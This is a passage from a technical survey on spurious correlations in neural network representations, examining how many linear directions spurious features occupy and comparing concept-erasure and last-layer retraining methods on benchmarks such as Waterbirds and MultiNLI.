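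Sampling noise also matters, and it affects covariances more than averages. Whichever type of bird the method uses on Waterbirds, it must estimate one of the two 2,048-dimensional covariance matrices from at most 184 pictures. Wang and colleagues reduce the number of coordinates first, and they warn that noise can make the nonzero eigenvalues of the difference between the matrices indistinguishable from the zero ones. They address this by combining the subspaces from several pairs of environments, which isn't possible with only two environments. *Anchoring the Eigengap* (2026) shows that as the sample shrinks, the gap between the eigenvalues of signal and noise narrows and the estimated subspace becomes unstable. If the directions are badly estimated, ISR-Cov might need five of them to cover a single true one, much as INLP needed many rounds to erase gender.

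Noise is a less convincing explanation for ISR-Mean's shortfall. Wang and colleagues also tested it on Waterbirds with environment labels for only a random 10% of the training images, which leaves about 18 landbirds on water, or about six waterbirds on land, for estimating an average. Worst-group accuracy was still 73.4%, compared with 76.1% using all the labels. Ten times as many labels added less than three points, so a more precise estimate would probably not make up the six-point shortfall.

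So a second background direction in the ERM network is plausible, but a better choice of the first direction could also explain the result. Running ISR-Cov with $d_s$ fixed at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and publishing the whole curve, would help settle this.

### Ten colours instead of two backgrounds

The 2023 extension includes a test with a much higher ceiling. Multi-class coloured MNIST has ten handwritten digits in ten colours. Each digit usually appears in its own colour in training, and in a random colour at test time. Wang and colleagues used the colours as environments, so ISR-Multiclass, the version that pools averages over $k$ classes, could find up to

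$$k(E - 1) = 10 \times 9 = 90$$

directions. If colour shifted the representation of every digit in the same way, there would be at most nine. If the network stored each colour as a mixture of red, green and blue, three would be enough. A count here would therefore have been informative, but the paper reports only accuracy.

| Accuracy of the ERM network | Before | After ISR-Multiclass |
|---|---|---|
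| Average over all 100 groups | 58.2% | 78.5% |
| Ten worst groups | 2.4% | 39.6% |
| Worst group | 0% | 21.9% |

The last figure has a standard deviation of 13.4 points over five runs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small groups, about 300 images each. ISR-Multiclass also raised worst-group accuracy from 8.3% to 34.3% for networks trained with IRM. These accuracies are all far below the 99% average accuracy of a predictor that ignores colour. Either colour survived in directions that the method missed, or the network had learned the digits poorly. Retraining the last layer on data with random colours would have distinguished these explanations, but the paper does not include that comparison.

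The method's singular values would be an imperfect substitute for a count. For each digit, ISR-Multiclass finds the nine leading directions in which the averages differ and scales each to length 1. It then stacks the directions for all ten digits and looks for ones that recur. A direction's singular value ranges from 1, if it is unique to one digit, to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, if all ten digits share it. The singular values therefore measure how consistently a direction appears across digits, regardless of how large the shift along it is.

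Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict how far items of clothing had been rotated in pictures where redness increased with the angle. They grouped the pictures by redness to form environments, and tuned the number of directions and the degree of shrinking on validation data. The typical error of the ERM network fell only from 0.262 to 0.247, while a predictor without the colour shortcut reached 0.112.

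### Splitting the classifier instead of the data

The averages of the representation are one thing that can differ between environments. The best classifier is another, and it is closer to what IRM asks about. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, write the last-layer weights for environment $i$ as

$$w_i = w_c + W_s \gamma_i,$$

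where $w_c$ is common to all environments, the $k$ columns of $W_s$ are directions in which the classifiers may differ, and $\gamma_i$ says how much of each direction environment $i$ uses. They require $w_c$ to be perpendicular to $W_s$. After training they throw away $W_s$ and every $\gamma_i$ and keep $w_c$.

Suppose there is one core and one spurious coordinate, and the best classifiers in three environments are $(1, 2)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their average is $(1, 0.5)$, which still uses the spurious coordinate because that coordinate is positively correlated with the label overall. The classifiers differ only along $(0, 1)$, so with $k = 1$, removing that direction from the average leaves $(1, 0)$.

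With real data each $w_i$ also contains noise, so choosing $k$ involves a trade-off. Piratla and colleagues analyse the two extremes. At $k = 0$ the method averages the classifiers, which suppresses noise well but keeps any spurious weight that doesn't cancel. At $k = E - 1$ it removes every difference between the training environments, but the resulting $w_c$ is noisier. The best $k$ lies between these extremes and depends on the noise and on the dimension and strength of the environment-specific components.

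They tested this on recordings of ten spoken words, with each speaker as an environment and new speakers in the test set. This is one of the few experiments in this literature with many environments and several assumed ranks. Rank 0 in the table is ERM.

| Assumed rank $k$ | 50 speakers | 100 speakers | 200 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 80.0% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 74.1% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 80.6% | 87.5% |
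| 9 | 73.0% | 80.1% | 87.5% |
| 24 | 72.3% | 80.5% | 87.4% |

Removing one direction gives the best accuracy with 50 or 100 speakers. The analysis predicts a low optimum for small numbers of speakers even if voices differ in many ways, because the extra directions are too noisy to be worth removing. With 200 speakers, removing between 4 and 9 directions works best, but the gain over removing one is 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The penalty for removing too many directions clearly shrinks with more speakers. Removing 24 directions instead of one lowers accuracy by 1.8 points with 50 speakers but does not lower it with 200, so the 200-speaker data are compatible with one relevant direction or with two dozen.

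The assumed rank can also differ from the number of directions in the representation, because each class has its own $W_s$. With ten words as classes, rank 1 allows ten different directions, one per word. Piratla and colleagues also train the network together with the decomposition, so the representation can adapt to the rank they chose. A good result at rank 1 is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary ERM network.

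More speakers helped far more than any choice of rank. ERM gained 14 points between 50 and 200 speakers, and by 1,000 speakers it was at 90.8%, compared with 91.3% for the decomposition. (More speakers also meant more recordings, so variety may not deserve all the credit.)

In another experiment, on handwritten digits rotated by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, they set $k = 1$ because the environments differ only in the amount of rotation. Accuracy on the unseen angles of 0 and 90 degrees rose from 93.6% to 94.7%, and the discarded component sorted the training angles in the right order. This is good evidence that the component captured rotation, but it doesn't show that rotation takes only one direction, since a quantity that varies with a single number can still trace a curve. A network that encodes the angle $\theta$ as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ needs two directions for it, and five angles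 could reveal up to four. The redness of the clothes could also take more than one direction, for the same reason.

### Measuring the whole spectrum

A more direct measurement would use an ordinary trained network and many environments, say 200 hospitals. One would average the representations for each label in each hospital, then compute the variance of these averages along their principal directions. The covariance matrix of the averages is, up to a constant factor, the matrix of differences that Zhou and colleagues use. As with the 200 kinds of scenery, the design would allow up to 199 directions, so a low number would reflect the network and the hospitals rather than a limit of the design.

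The comparison would need to separate real shifts from sampling noise. If each average comes from 100 images and each of 2,048 coordinates has variance 1 within a hospital, chance alone gives the averages a variance of 0.01 along each coordinate, or about 20 in total. Three real shifts with a variance of 1 each would add only 3, so the effective rank of the raw spectrum would mostly reflect noise. Computing the averages twice, on separate halves of the images, would help because only real shifts recur in both halves. The speech data of Piratla and colleagues, with up to 1,000 speakers, would suit this test, but they report accuracies, not a spectrum.

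*Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) examines the spectrum of the total variance in fine-tuned networks, not of the differences between environments. It hypothesizes that the first few principal directions separate the classes, the next ones reflect differences between environments, and the last are noise. To test this, the study trained small classifiers on windows of 256 consecutive directions. As the window moved past the first few directions, accuracy in predicting the class fell sharply, while accuracy in predicting the environment rose at first and then declined only slowly. Clusters of the representations showed a similar pattern on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object.

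This counts against the idea that information about the environment always sits in a few leading directions. But it doesn't show how many directions hold that information, because a classifier given a window of 256 directions could succeed by using two of them or all of them. Also, even if a classifier can read from the representation whether a picture is a sketch or a photograph, that information need not be spurious in the sense of the theorems, which concern features whose link with the label changes between environments.

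## Can the spurious directions be separated from the useful ones?

A small spurious subspace helps only if removing it leaves the core features intact. When the spurious attribute and the label are correlated in the training data, the direction that best predicts the attribute usually contains part of the core features, so removing that direction damages them. Researchers can avoid this by using data in which the correlation is broken, or by making assumptions about how core and spurious features are arranged in the representation.

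### The tilted probe

Suppose bird and background are easy to separate because a representation has one coordinate for each. Let $y$ be 1 for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, and let $a$ be 1 for water and $-1$ for land. The bird coordinate $c$ is $y$ plus noise, and the background coordinate $s$ is $a$ plus noise, where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 90% of the pictures. A classifier that uses only $c$ is right 84% of the time in each of the four bird-background groups.

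A least-squares probe for the background has weights proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 1.36 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the matrix is the covariance of the two coordinates and the vector is their covariance with $a$. The probe leans about 30 degrees towards the bird coordinate, because the bird is a second clue to the background. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves only the combination $0.86c - 0.51s$. Waterbirds average 0.35 on it when they are on water and 1.37 when they are on land. A new classifier fitted to this combination is right only 64% of the time when bird and background match, and 91% of the time when they don't. It now treats water as evidence against a waterbird.

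LEACE, which makes the averages for water and land equal, does worse here. Pictures with water contain more waterbirds, so their bird coordinate is also higher on average. The difference between the water and land averages therefore lies along $(0.8, 1)$, 39 degrees from the background axis. After LEACE erases that direction, the averages can be equal only if a negative weight on the background cancels the difference in the bird coordinate. Accuracy is then 56% on matching pictures and 92% on the others.

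INLP would run a second round because the remaining combination still averages slightly higher for water than for land. That round would remove the combination and leave nothing. INLP would count two directions for a background that occupies one, so correlated core features are another reason to distrust its large counts.

Comparing pictures of the same kind of bird avoids the tilt. Waterbirds average $(1, 1)$ on water and $(1, -1)$ on land, and the difference, $(0, 2)$, lies exactly along the background axis. ISR-Mean makes this comparison. It works as long as the mix of species is the same on both backgrounds.

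### Removal that ruins a good classifier

In the example, the probe tilts because the bird coordinate makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a max-margin probe can tilt even when tilting doesn't improve its accuracy. For instance, four training pictures might have bird and background coordinates $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ for water, and $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$ for land. The background coordinate alone separates water from land perfectly, with the nearest pictures at distance 1 from the boundary. Giving both coordinates equal weight also separates them perfectly, but puts every picture at distance $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The max-margin probe therefore tilts by 45 degrees. In general, the proof requires that the core features also predict the attribute for the examples nearest the untilted boundary.

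A second theorem shows that if the probe uses both kinds of feature, the first projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo this. If the probe uses only core features, the projection damages those and leaves the attribute unchanged. With enough rounds, INLP can reduce the whole representation to zero.

To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier only on examples with a single value of the attribute, such as sentence pairs without negation words, so that it would not learn to use the attribute. Removing the attribute should then not have lowered accuracy. But on MultiNLI, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the data used for removal contained any correlation between negation and contradiction. On two collections of tweets, with the writer's gender and race as the attributes, accuracy fell below 60%. They kept the classifier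 frozen throughout these tests, so refitting it might have recovered some of the loss.

Stopping early is not a safe remedy. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the attribute to be removed was sentence length. With 80% agreement between the two, task accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, which was a larger shift than before any removal. Adversarial training, which adjusts the representation to defeat a probe, also failed to remove the attribute fully, and it could make a classifier that had not used the attribute start using it.

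These results also undermine the usual criterion for success, which is that a probe predicts the attribute no better than chance. When an attribute is correlated with the core features, as gender is with profession in the biographies, hiding it completely requires hiding part of those features too. Researchers who remove directions until they meet this criterion will therefore count some core information as part of the attribute.

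### Neurons that respond to the background

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) looked for spurious features without fitting a probe. They used three pretrained image networks, not trained further on Waterbirds, and a segmentation program that marked the bird's pixels. For each neuron (one coordinate of the representation), they estimated how strongly each pixel affected the neuron's value. A neuron's score was the average effect of the bird's pixels minus the average effect of the background's. They then fitted a linear classifier to only the highest-scoring neurons.

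On ResNet-50, keeping only the top 50 neurons improved worst-group accuracy significantly, and keeping up to about 260 still helped somewhat. The control was a random rotation of the representation, which preserves all the information and every angle but makes each new coordinate a mixture of many old ones. Selecting the best coordinates after rotation worked significantly worse, so the gain did not come merely from having fewer coordinates. Some neurons in ResNet-50 are tied more closely to the bird than others.

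The second network, RegNetY, behaved similarly, but DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, did not. Keeping only its 100 best neurons lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%, and keeping 700 left it nearly unchanged at 88.6%. Its scores also varied less from neuron to neuron, which suggests that most of its neurons encode both bird and background.

Darbinyan and colleagues saw no gain on ResNet-50 until they discarded almost 1,800 of its 2,048 neurons. Background information is evidently spread across many neurons, but it could still lie in a few directions, because one direction can involve every neuron.

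They therefore looked for a better set of coordinates with a linear autoencoder. A linear encoder splits the representation $h$ into three parts: $h_y$ for the label, $h_a$ for the background, and a remainder. A linear decoder rebuilds $h$ from all three. Training minimizes

$$\text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \text{CE}(\hat a, a) + 10\,\|\hat h - h\| + 50\,\text{HSIC}(h_y, h_a).$$

The first two terms are the losses for predicting the label from $h_y$ and the background from $h_a$. The third penalizes errors in rebuilding $h$, and the fourth penalizes statistical dependence between $h_y$ and $h_a$. The fourth term would be a mistake on the original data, where bird and background are dependent, so Darbinyan and colleagues repeated examples from the rare groups until all four groups were equally common.

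The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The last row is a rough upper limit, from classifiers fitted to part of the balanced test set.

| Input to the linear classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Neurons most tied to the bird | 67.7% (100 kept) | 88.0% (350 kept) | 88.6% (700 kept) |
| Label part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
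| 20 leading components of that part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Whole representation, balanced data | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Even in DINOv2, then, a linear map could separate most of what selecting neurons could not. The encoder only restricts the choice of classifier to ones that mostly use the bird. It adds no information, since any linear classifier on $h_y$ is also a linear classifier on $h$. The restriction comes from group labels and balanced groups, which DFR also relies on, so the result does not show that the same split could be found from correlated data.

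These results also don't show how many directions are spurious, because the size of each part is a design choice and the 20 components describe the useful part. Reducing the original representation to its 20 leading components in the same way lowered worst-group accuracy in all three networks, to 51.3% in ResNet-50. This is consistent with background features being among the leading directions, although the reduction may also have discarded details of the birds.

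### Fitting both directions together

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, tried to correct the tilt without balancing the data. They assume that the spurious and core subspaces are orthogonal, meaning that every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. The method, in its 2024 revision, works as follows:

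1. Fit two logistic probes at once, one for the attribute and one for the label, and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular.
2. Project out the label's direction and fit both probes again. Repeat until no further label direction passes the tests described below. The attribute direction found at this point should contain little core information.
3. Remove that attribute direction from the original representation and start again. Stop when a new attribute direction fails the tests.

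An attribute direction must predict the attribute better than a constant guess would, and better than it predicts the label. Label directions must meet the same two criteria with the roles reversed. Both criteria weight the four groups equally, so the rare pictures in which the bird and background don't match count as much as the common ones.

In the two-coordinate example, this recovers the right axes. Trained separately, each probe would lean 30 degrees towards the other's coordinate. If they must stay perpendicular, one can lean in only if the other leans away by the same angle. That hurts the second probe more than it helps the first, so the best joint solution is for neither to lean.

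Holstege and colleagues trained models on data in which the spurious attribute and the label agreed 90% of the time, and tested them on data without the correlation. For MultiNLI, the attribute was a pair of exclamation marks added to the second sentence. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
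| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| R-LACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |
| Group-weighted ERM | 87.6% | 77.9% | 68.8% |

All the methods scored about 87.5% on Waterbirds when the training data had no correlation between bird and background, so the correlation is what causes the older erasure methods to lose accuracy. The errors also follow the same pattern as in the two-coordinate example. After LEACE, accuracy was 61% and 79% in the two groups where bird and background match, and 91% and 95% in the other two.

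The last row of the table weakens the case for separating the subspaces. Group-weighted ERM only refits the last layer while sampling the groups equally. It uses the same labels as joint subspace estimation, and it did about as well on Waterbirds and better on the other two datasets. When the agreement between bird and background on Waterbirds rose to 95%, group-weighted ERM scored 86.4% and joint subspace estimation 83.3%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that noise explains the gap, since few pictures are left in which bird and background disagree.

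Joint estimation can do better when the core and spurious coordinates are correlated even among examples with the same pair of labels, because balancing the labels cannot remove that correlation. In their artificial data, with a correlation of 0.8, worst-group accuracy was 81.4% for joint subspace estimation, 75.0% for group-weighted ERM and 54.0% for LEACE. But the data contained exactly one core and one spurious direction, perpendicular to each other, as the method assumes.

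On an example from the same artificial data, joint estimation removed one direction and INLP removed two, the second of which mostly carried core information. For Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, Holstege and colleagues report accuracies but not the number of directions removed. That number would depend on sample size, because weaker directions pass a significance test when there are more data. It would also depend on which label is easier to predict, because the second test compares the two losses. Holstege and colleagues include an adjustable offset to account for this. Without it, accuracy fell on artificial data that combined an easily predicted attribute with a strong correlation.

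### Are real features orthogonal?

Nobody has shown that the spurious and useful directions are orthogonal, and Holstege and colleagues leave tests of this assumption to future work. Joint estimation succeeded on Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests that orthogonality is a usable approximation there. On MultiNLI, it did worse than LEACE at 90% agreement, and they suspect that BERT's representations of the two attributes overlap after training. In artificial data with the two directions 75 degrees apart, joint estimation removed a small part of the core direction and left a small part of the spurious one, but still beat the other erasure methods. They did not report results for smaller angles.

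Whether the assumption holds also depends on the units of the coordinates. The vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which are only 53 degrees apart. Standardizing or whitening a representation, as several last-layer methods do, can therefore create or destroy orthogonality.

Waterbirds images are composites, so the bird and background directions could be measured directly. One could paste the same birds onto many backgrounds, and many birds onto the same backgrounds, and compare the directions in which the representation moves. If the two sets of directions are known and linearly independent, a linear map can remove one and keep the other even if they aren't orthogonal, although small angles between them amplify noise.

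### Erasure that preserves the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, drop the orthogonality assumption. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for a linear map $P$ with

$$P\,\text{Cov}(h, a) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\text{Cov}(h, y) = \text{Cov}(h, y).$$

SPLINCE erases the attribute for linear probes, as LEACE does, while keeping the representation's covariance with the label exactly as it was. Among the maps that meet both conditions, it chooses the one that changes the representations least. The representation's covariance vectors with the attribute and with the label must point in different directions, so SPLINCE fails if the attribute and label become indistinguishable.

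In the two-coordinate example, the covariance vectors are $(0.8, 1)$ for the background and $(1, 0.8)$ for the label, and the map is

$$P\begin{pmatrix} c \\ s \end{pmatrix} \approx 2.78\,(c - 0.8s)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

SPLINCE and LEACE both leave only multiples of $c - 0.8s$. LEACE shrinks the first coordinate's covariance with the label from 1 to 0.24. SPLINCE restores it to 1 by scaling up the remaining signal and its noise together. A refitted classifier is still right only 56% of the time when bird and background match.

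The same holds in higher dimensions. LEACE and SPLINCE discard the same direction, $\text{Cov}(h, a)$, so a last layer refitted without a penalty makes the same predictions after either method. SPLINCE can help if the last layer stays frozen, or if a penalty on its weights makes the scale of each direction matter. This makes it suitable for tasks such as hiding gender in biographies while still predicting professions, where it did better than earlier methods.

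The second condition is harder to justify for spurious correlations. In the example, the background coordinate has a covariance of 0.8 with the label only because most waterbirds in the training data are on water. SPLINCE preserves that covariance along with the rest, because neither condition distinguishes a core feature from a spurious one.

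## Why would training put spurious information into few directions?

If training itself compressed spurious features into a few directions, $d_s$ would generally be small in trained networks, whatever labels a benchmark had. Researchers have described two processes that might do this. In neural collapse, the representations of each class converge on a single point late in training. In the other, a strong shortcut takes over the leading directions of the representation early in training. Neural collapse has not appeared on the standard benchmarks. Strong shortcuts do lower the effective rank of the whole representation, but the spurious part could still have many dimensions.

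### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers for hundreds of epochs, well past zero training error. In this last phase, the representations of each class's training images moved towards their average, until the variation within classes almost vanished. The averages of the $C$ classes settled at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. The averages therefore form an equilateral triangle when there are three classes and sit at opposite ends of a line when there are two.

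As in linear erasure, the differences between $C$ averages span at most $C - 1$ directions in any network. In a collapsed network, the representations also hardly vary in any other direction. Theory also gives a reason to expect collapse in modern architectures. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) states that collapsed solutions are the best ones for the regularized training objective.

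A fully collapsed Waterbirds network would give every training picture of a waterbird the same representation, whether the background was water or land. A probe could still guess the background from the bird with 95% accuracy, because the two match that often. Among waterbirds alone, it could not tell the backgrounds apart, so the background would have no direction of its own. But this holds only for the training pictures. ISR-Mean would find no difference between the training environments, even though a new environment could still shift the representation.

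*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed that collapse happens on training data but found that it does not happen on test data. Suppose that new pictures still stayed on the line between the two class points, at position $c + 2s$, where $c$ is 1 for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, and $s$ is 1 for water and $-1$ for land. Waterbirds would then be at 3 on water and $-1$ on land, and landbirds at 1 on water and $-3$ on land. No threshold separates the two kinds of bird, so retraining the last layer could not help.

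In real Waterbirds networks, however, Izmailov and colleagues could predict both the bird and the background from the same representation, each with about 91% accuracy in its worst group. A single line doesn't allow both, so the representations of new pictures must vary in at least two directions. They could vary in more, because collapse on the training pictures doesn't limit the number of directions for new ones.

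### Collapse when there is a shortcut

The datasets in the 2020 study had equally large classes and no planted shortcut. Hill and colleagues, who found no collapse on the four standard benchmarks, measured it with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it isn't zero. Collapse would drive this number to zero. On every dataset it fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

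For a two-class task, this measure provides very little information about dimension. $\Sigma_B$ then has only one direction, the line between the two class averages, and the formula reduces to $2v/D^2$, where $v$ is the variance within classes along that line and $D$ is the distance between the averages. Background variation perpendicular to the line does not affect the value, however many directions it fills. The result does show that the representations failed to collapse even along this line, but a value of zero would not have shown that the background was gone.

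Hill and colleagues also seem to have measured the image networks before the final pooling step, which averages each feature over 49 positions in the picture. Their ResNet-50 representations have 100,352 coordinates, 49 times the usual 2,048. The averaged representation might be closer to collapse, since averaging removes differences in where things appear.

*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tracked collapse on a task with ten classes. In 95% of the training images, each class of object appeared with its own type of image corruption, and the other 5% broke this pattern. The measures of collapse fell quickly for the first 60 epochs, as the network arranged its representation around the corruptions, then stalled well above zero for the rest of the 500 epochs. On the same kind of images without a shortcut, they went to zero. Wang, Sun and colleagues think the exceptional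 images stop the collapse because their representations start out near the wrong class and there are too few of them to rearrange the network's whole representation.

They would expect the collapse to finish if all the images had followed the shortcut. The ten corruptions would then occupy at most nine directions, but only because there are ten labels.

### Stronger shortcuts, lower rank

The best-controlled evidence on spectra comes from Park, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*. They gave each of ten handwritten digits its own background colour and varied the share of training images that followed this rule. They measured the effective rank of the representation before the last layer using the entropy of the normalized singular values, which equals $\log k$ when $k$ directions carry equal weight. The effective rank fell as the correlation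 grew stronger. It also fell with corrupted photographs of objects, and in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

Park and colleagues show the effective ranks only in graphs. However, an appendix to the 2022 version lists accuracy on test images without the correlation, along with the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) divided by the number of coordinates.

| Training images that follow the shortcut | Digits: accuracy | Digits: nuclear norm | Objects: accuracy | Objects: nuclear norm |
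|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no correlation) | 99.9% | 2.47 | 78.7% | 7.12 |
| 95% | 88.3% | 2.56 | 46.2% | 5.92 |
| 98% | 68.1% | 2.56 | 34.2% | 6.34 |
| 99% | 36.2% | 2.59 | 26.8% | 6.54 |
| 99.5% | 13.6% | 2.46 | 20.9% | 6.51 |

The nuclear norm does not fall steadily. This doesn't refute the main result, because the nuclear norm depends on the overall size of the representation as well as on how evenly the variance is spread. But the claim that "the rank falls" is about one particular measure.

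The missing variance may simply be what would have encoded the digit. At 99.5%, the digit network scored 13.6% on test images where going by colour alone would score about 10%, so it had almost stopped using the digit. Its leading singular values were at least as large as in the network trained without a shortcut, and the rest were smaller. This explanation would still slightly support the reply, because a representation built around colour would then need fewer directions than one built around shape.

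A second experiment supports this. Park and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards correlation between the coordinates and so pushes the representation into fewer directions. In one test, only 60% of the digits had their assigned colour. Without the extra term, accuracy was 99.5% on digits with the assigned colour and 97.8% on the others. With it, accuracy fell to 96.3% and 38.2%, so the network kept the colour but lost much of the information about the digit. I give this result more weight than the falling rank because they changed the rank and observed the effect.

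The colours were ten flat tints, which are about as simple as a shortcut can be, and real scenery may not compress as well.

Compression can also merge features. In another version of the task, the two halves of the background had separate colours. The left colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, and the right colour in 95%. The extra term lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 41.6% when only the right colour broke the pattern, and from 29.3% to 8.7% when only the left one did. The compressed network therefore relied more on both colours instead of dropping one.

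Park and colleagues also trained a decoder to rebuild images from the representations. It recovered both digit and colour from an ordinary network trained at 95% correlation. With a compressed network, the rebuilt digit was blurred and tended to turn into the digit usually paired with that colour. They conclude that the remaining directions mix core and spurious features. If so, compression leaves fewer spurious directions but makes them harder to remove without damaging core features.

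Shortcuts and simple representations don't always go together. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) found that larger learning rates made networks less reliant on spurious features and more compressible. Compressible here means that most of the coordinates or neurons contribute little. This differs from low rank, because vectors with a single nonzero coordinate each can together span all 2,048 dimensions.

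### Training without labels

Contrastive training uses no labels. The network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, and different representations to different images. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, tracked the variances along the principal directions during this training. It reports theoretical and empirical evidence that spurious features tend to dominate the early spectral modes, which leaves a collapsed or low-rank representation. A likely cause is that networks learn simple features first. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes a related failure, in which easy features irrelevant to the class suppress harder, relevant ones.

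If spurious features lie in the leading directions, evening out the variances should reduce their influence. Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) tried this during training in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* and report consistent gains with two contrastive-style methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. Park and colleagues, however, found that removing correlations between coordinates in SimCLR did not produce unbiased representations. The gains Ghanooni and colleagues report, like those from whitening on Waterbirds, suggest that spurious features have high variance, but don't show how many directions they occupy.

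### The rank of the whole and the rank of a part

An exact rank does limit the spurious part, since nothing in a three-dimensional representation can span more than three directions. An effective rank sets no such limit. Suppose that a representation has one core coordinate with variance 1,000 and 100 spurious coordinates with variance 1 each, all uncorrelated. Its participation ratio is

$$\frac{(1000 + 100)^2}{1000^2 + 100} \approx 1.2,$$

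although the spurious features fill 100 directions equally. The rescaling step in DFR would give all the coordinates the same variance and raise the ratio to 101 without adding any information. The entropy measure of Park and colleagues, converted to a number of directions, already gives about 57 before rescaling.

Now suppose there are 100 core coordinates and one spurious coordinate, all with variance 1. The ratio for the whole representation is 101, but the spurious part has only one dimension. We therefore can't infer the number of spurious directions from a network's effective rank. We could measure the spurious part on its own by pasting the same birds onto many backgrounds, as suggested earlier.

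### Colour that the network doesn't use

Training also doesn't reliably discard information that is useless for the task. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, coloured pictures of clothes using ten colours and trained networks to name the item. They varied the correlation between colour and item from perfect to none, training five networks at each level. A linear probe could read the colour from the networks' activations even when the colours were random.

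They then fitted the same kind of probe to centroids. A centroid is a vector of slopes: for each coordinate of a layer, it gives the change in the sum of the network's outputs per small increase in that coordinate. From the centroids, the probe could read colour only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task. Directions that encode a feature can therefore outnumber the directions a network uses. (Walker and colleagues call a feature "spurious" if the network represents it without using it, which is not the usual meaning in work on shortcuts.)

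The centroid test can miss features that a network uses. The network is linear between its last representation and its outputs, so the slopes there are the same for every picture, and no probe could read colour from centroids computed there, even if the last layer relied only on colour. The experiment also measures the accuracy of the probes, not the number of colour directions, which could be as high as nine.

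Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, count the directions a trained head uses. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a head with one hidden layer on its 2,048 features. Unlike a linear head for two labels, this head can depend on many directions. On Waterbirds, they combined the features of two pictures, taking the position along three directions from the first and everything else from the second. The head's prediction for the combination differed from its prediction for the first picture 6.8% of the time, and from its prediction for the second 36% of the time.

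Three directions therefore largely determined the output. But a new head trained without these three still reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 90.3% before, so the original head had used only a small part of the predictive information. Since these are average accuracies, the new head may have relied on the bird, on what was left of the background, or on both. The number of directions also varied with the training set-up. When the initial weights had a different scale, six directions were needed, and the prediction still changed 20.7% of the time.

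### Which layer to count in

Some layers compress the input more than others. ResNet-50 has 100,352 numbers per picture before pooling and 2,048 after it. For CivilComments, Hill and colleagues count 168,960 numbers per comment in BERT, enough for 220 vectors of 768 coordinates. Walker and colleagues point out that a later layer can map clearly separated activations to the same output, for instance if its weights are zero. So a feature that a probe finds in an early layer may never reach the last one.

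The number of directions can also grow with depth. Suppose the brightness of the background is a single number $t$, and a layer computes $\max(t, 0)$, $\max(t - 1, 0)$ and $\max(t - 2, 0)$. Brightness levels of 1, 2 and 3 then become $(1, 0, 0)$, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 2, 1)$, which span three dimensions instead of one.

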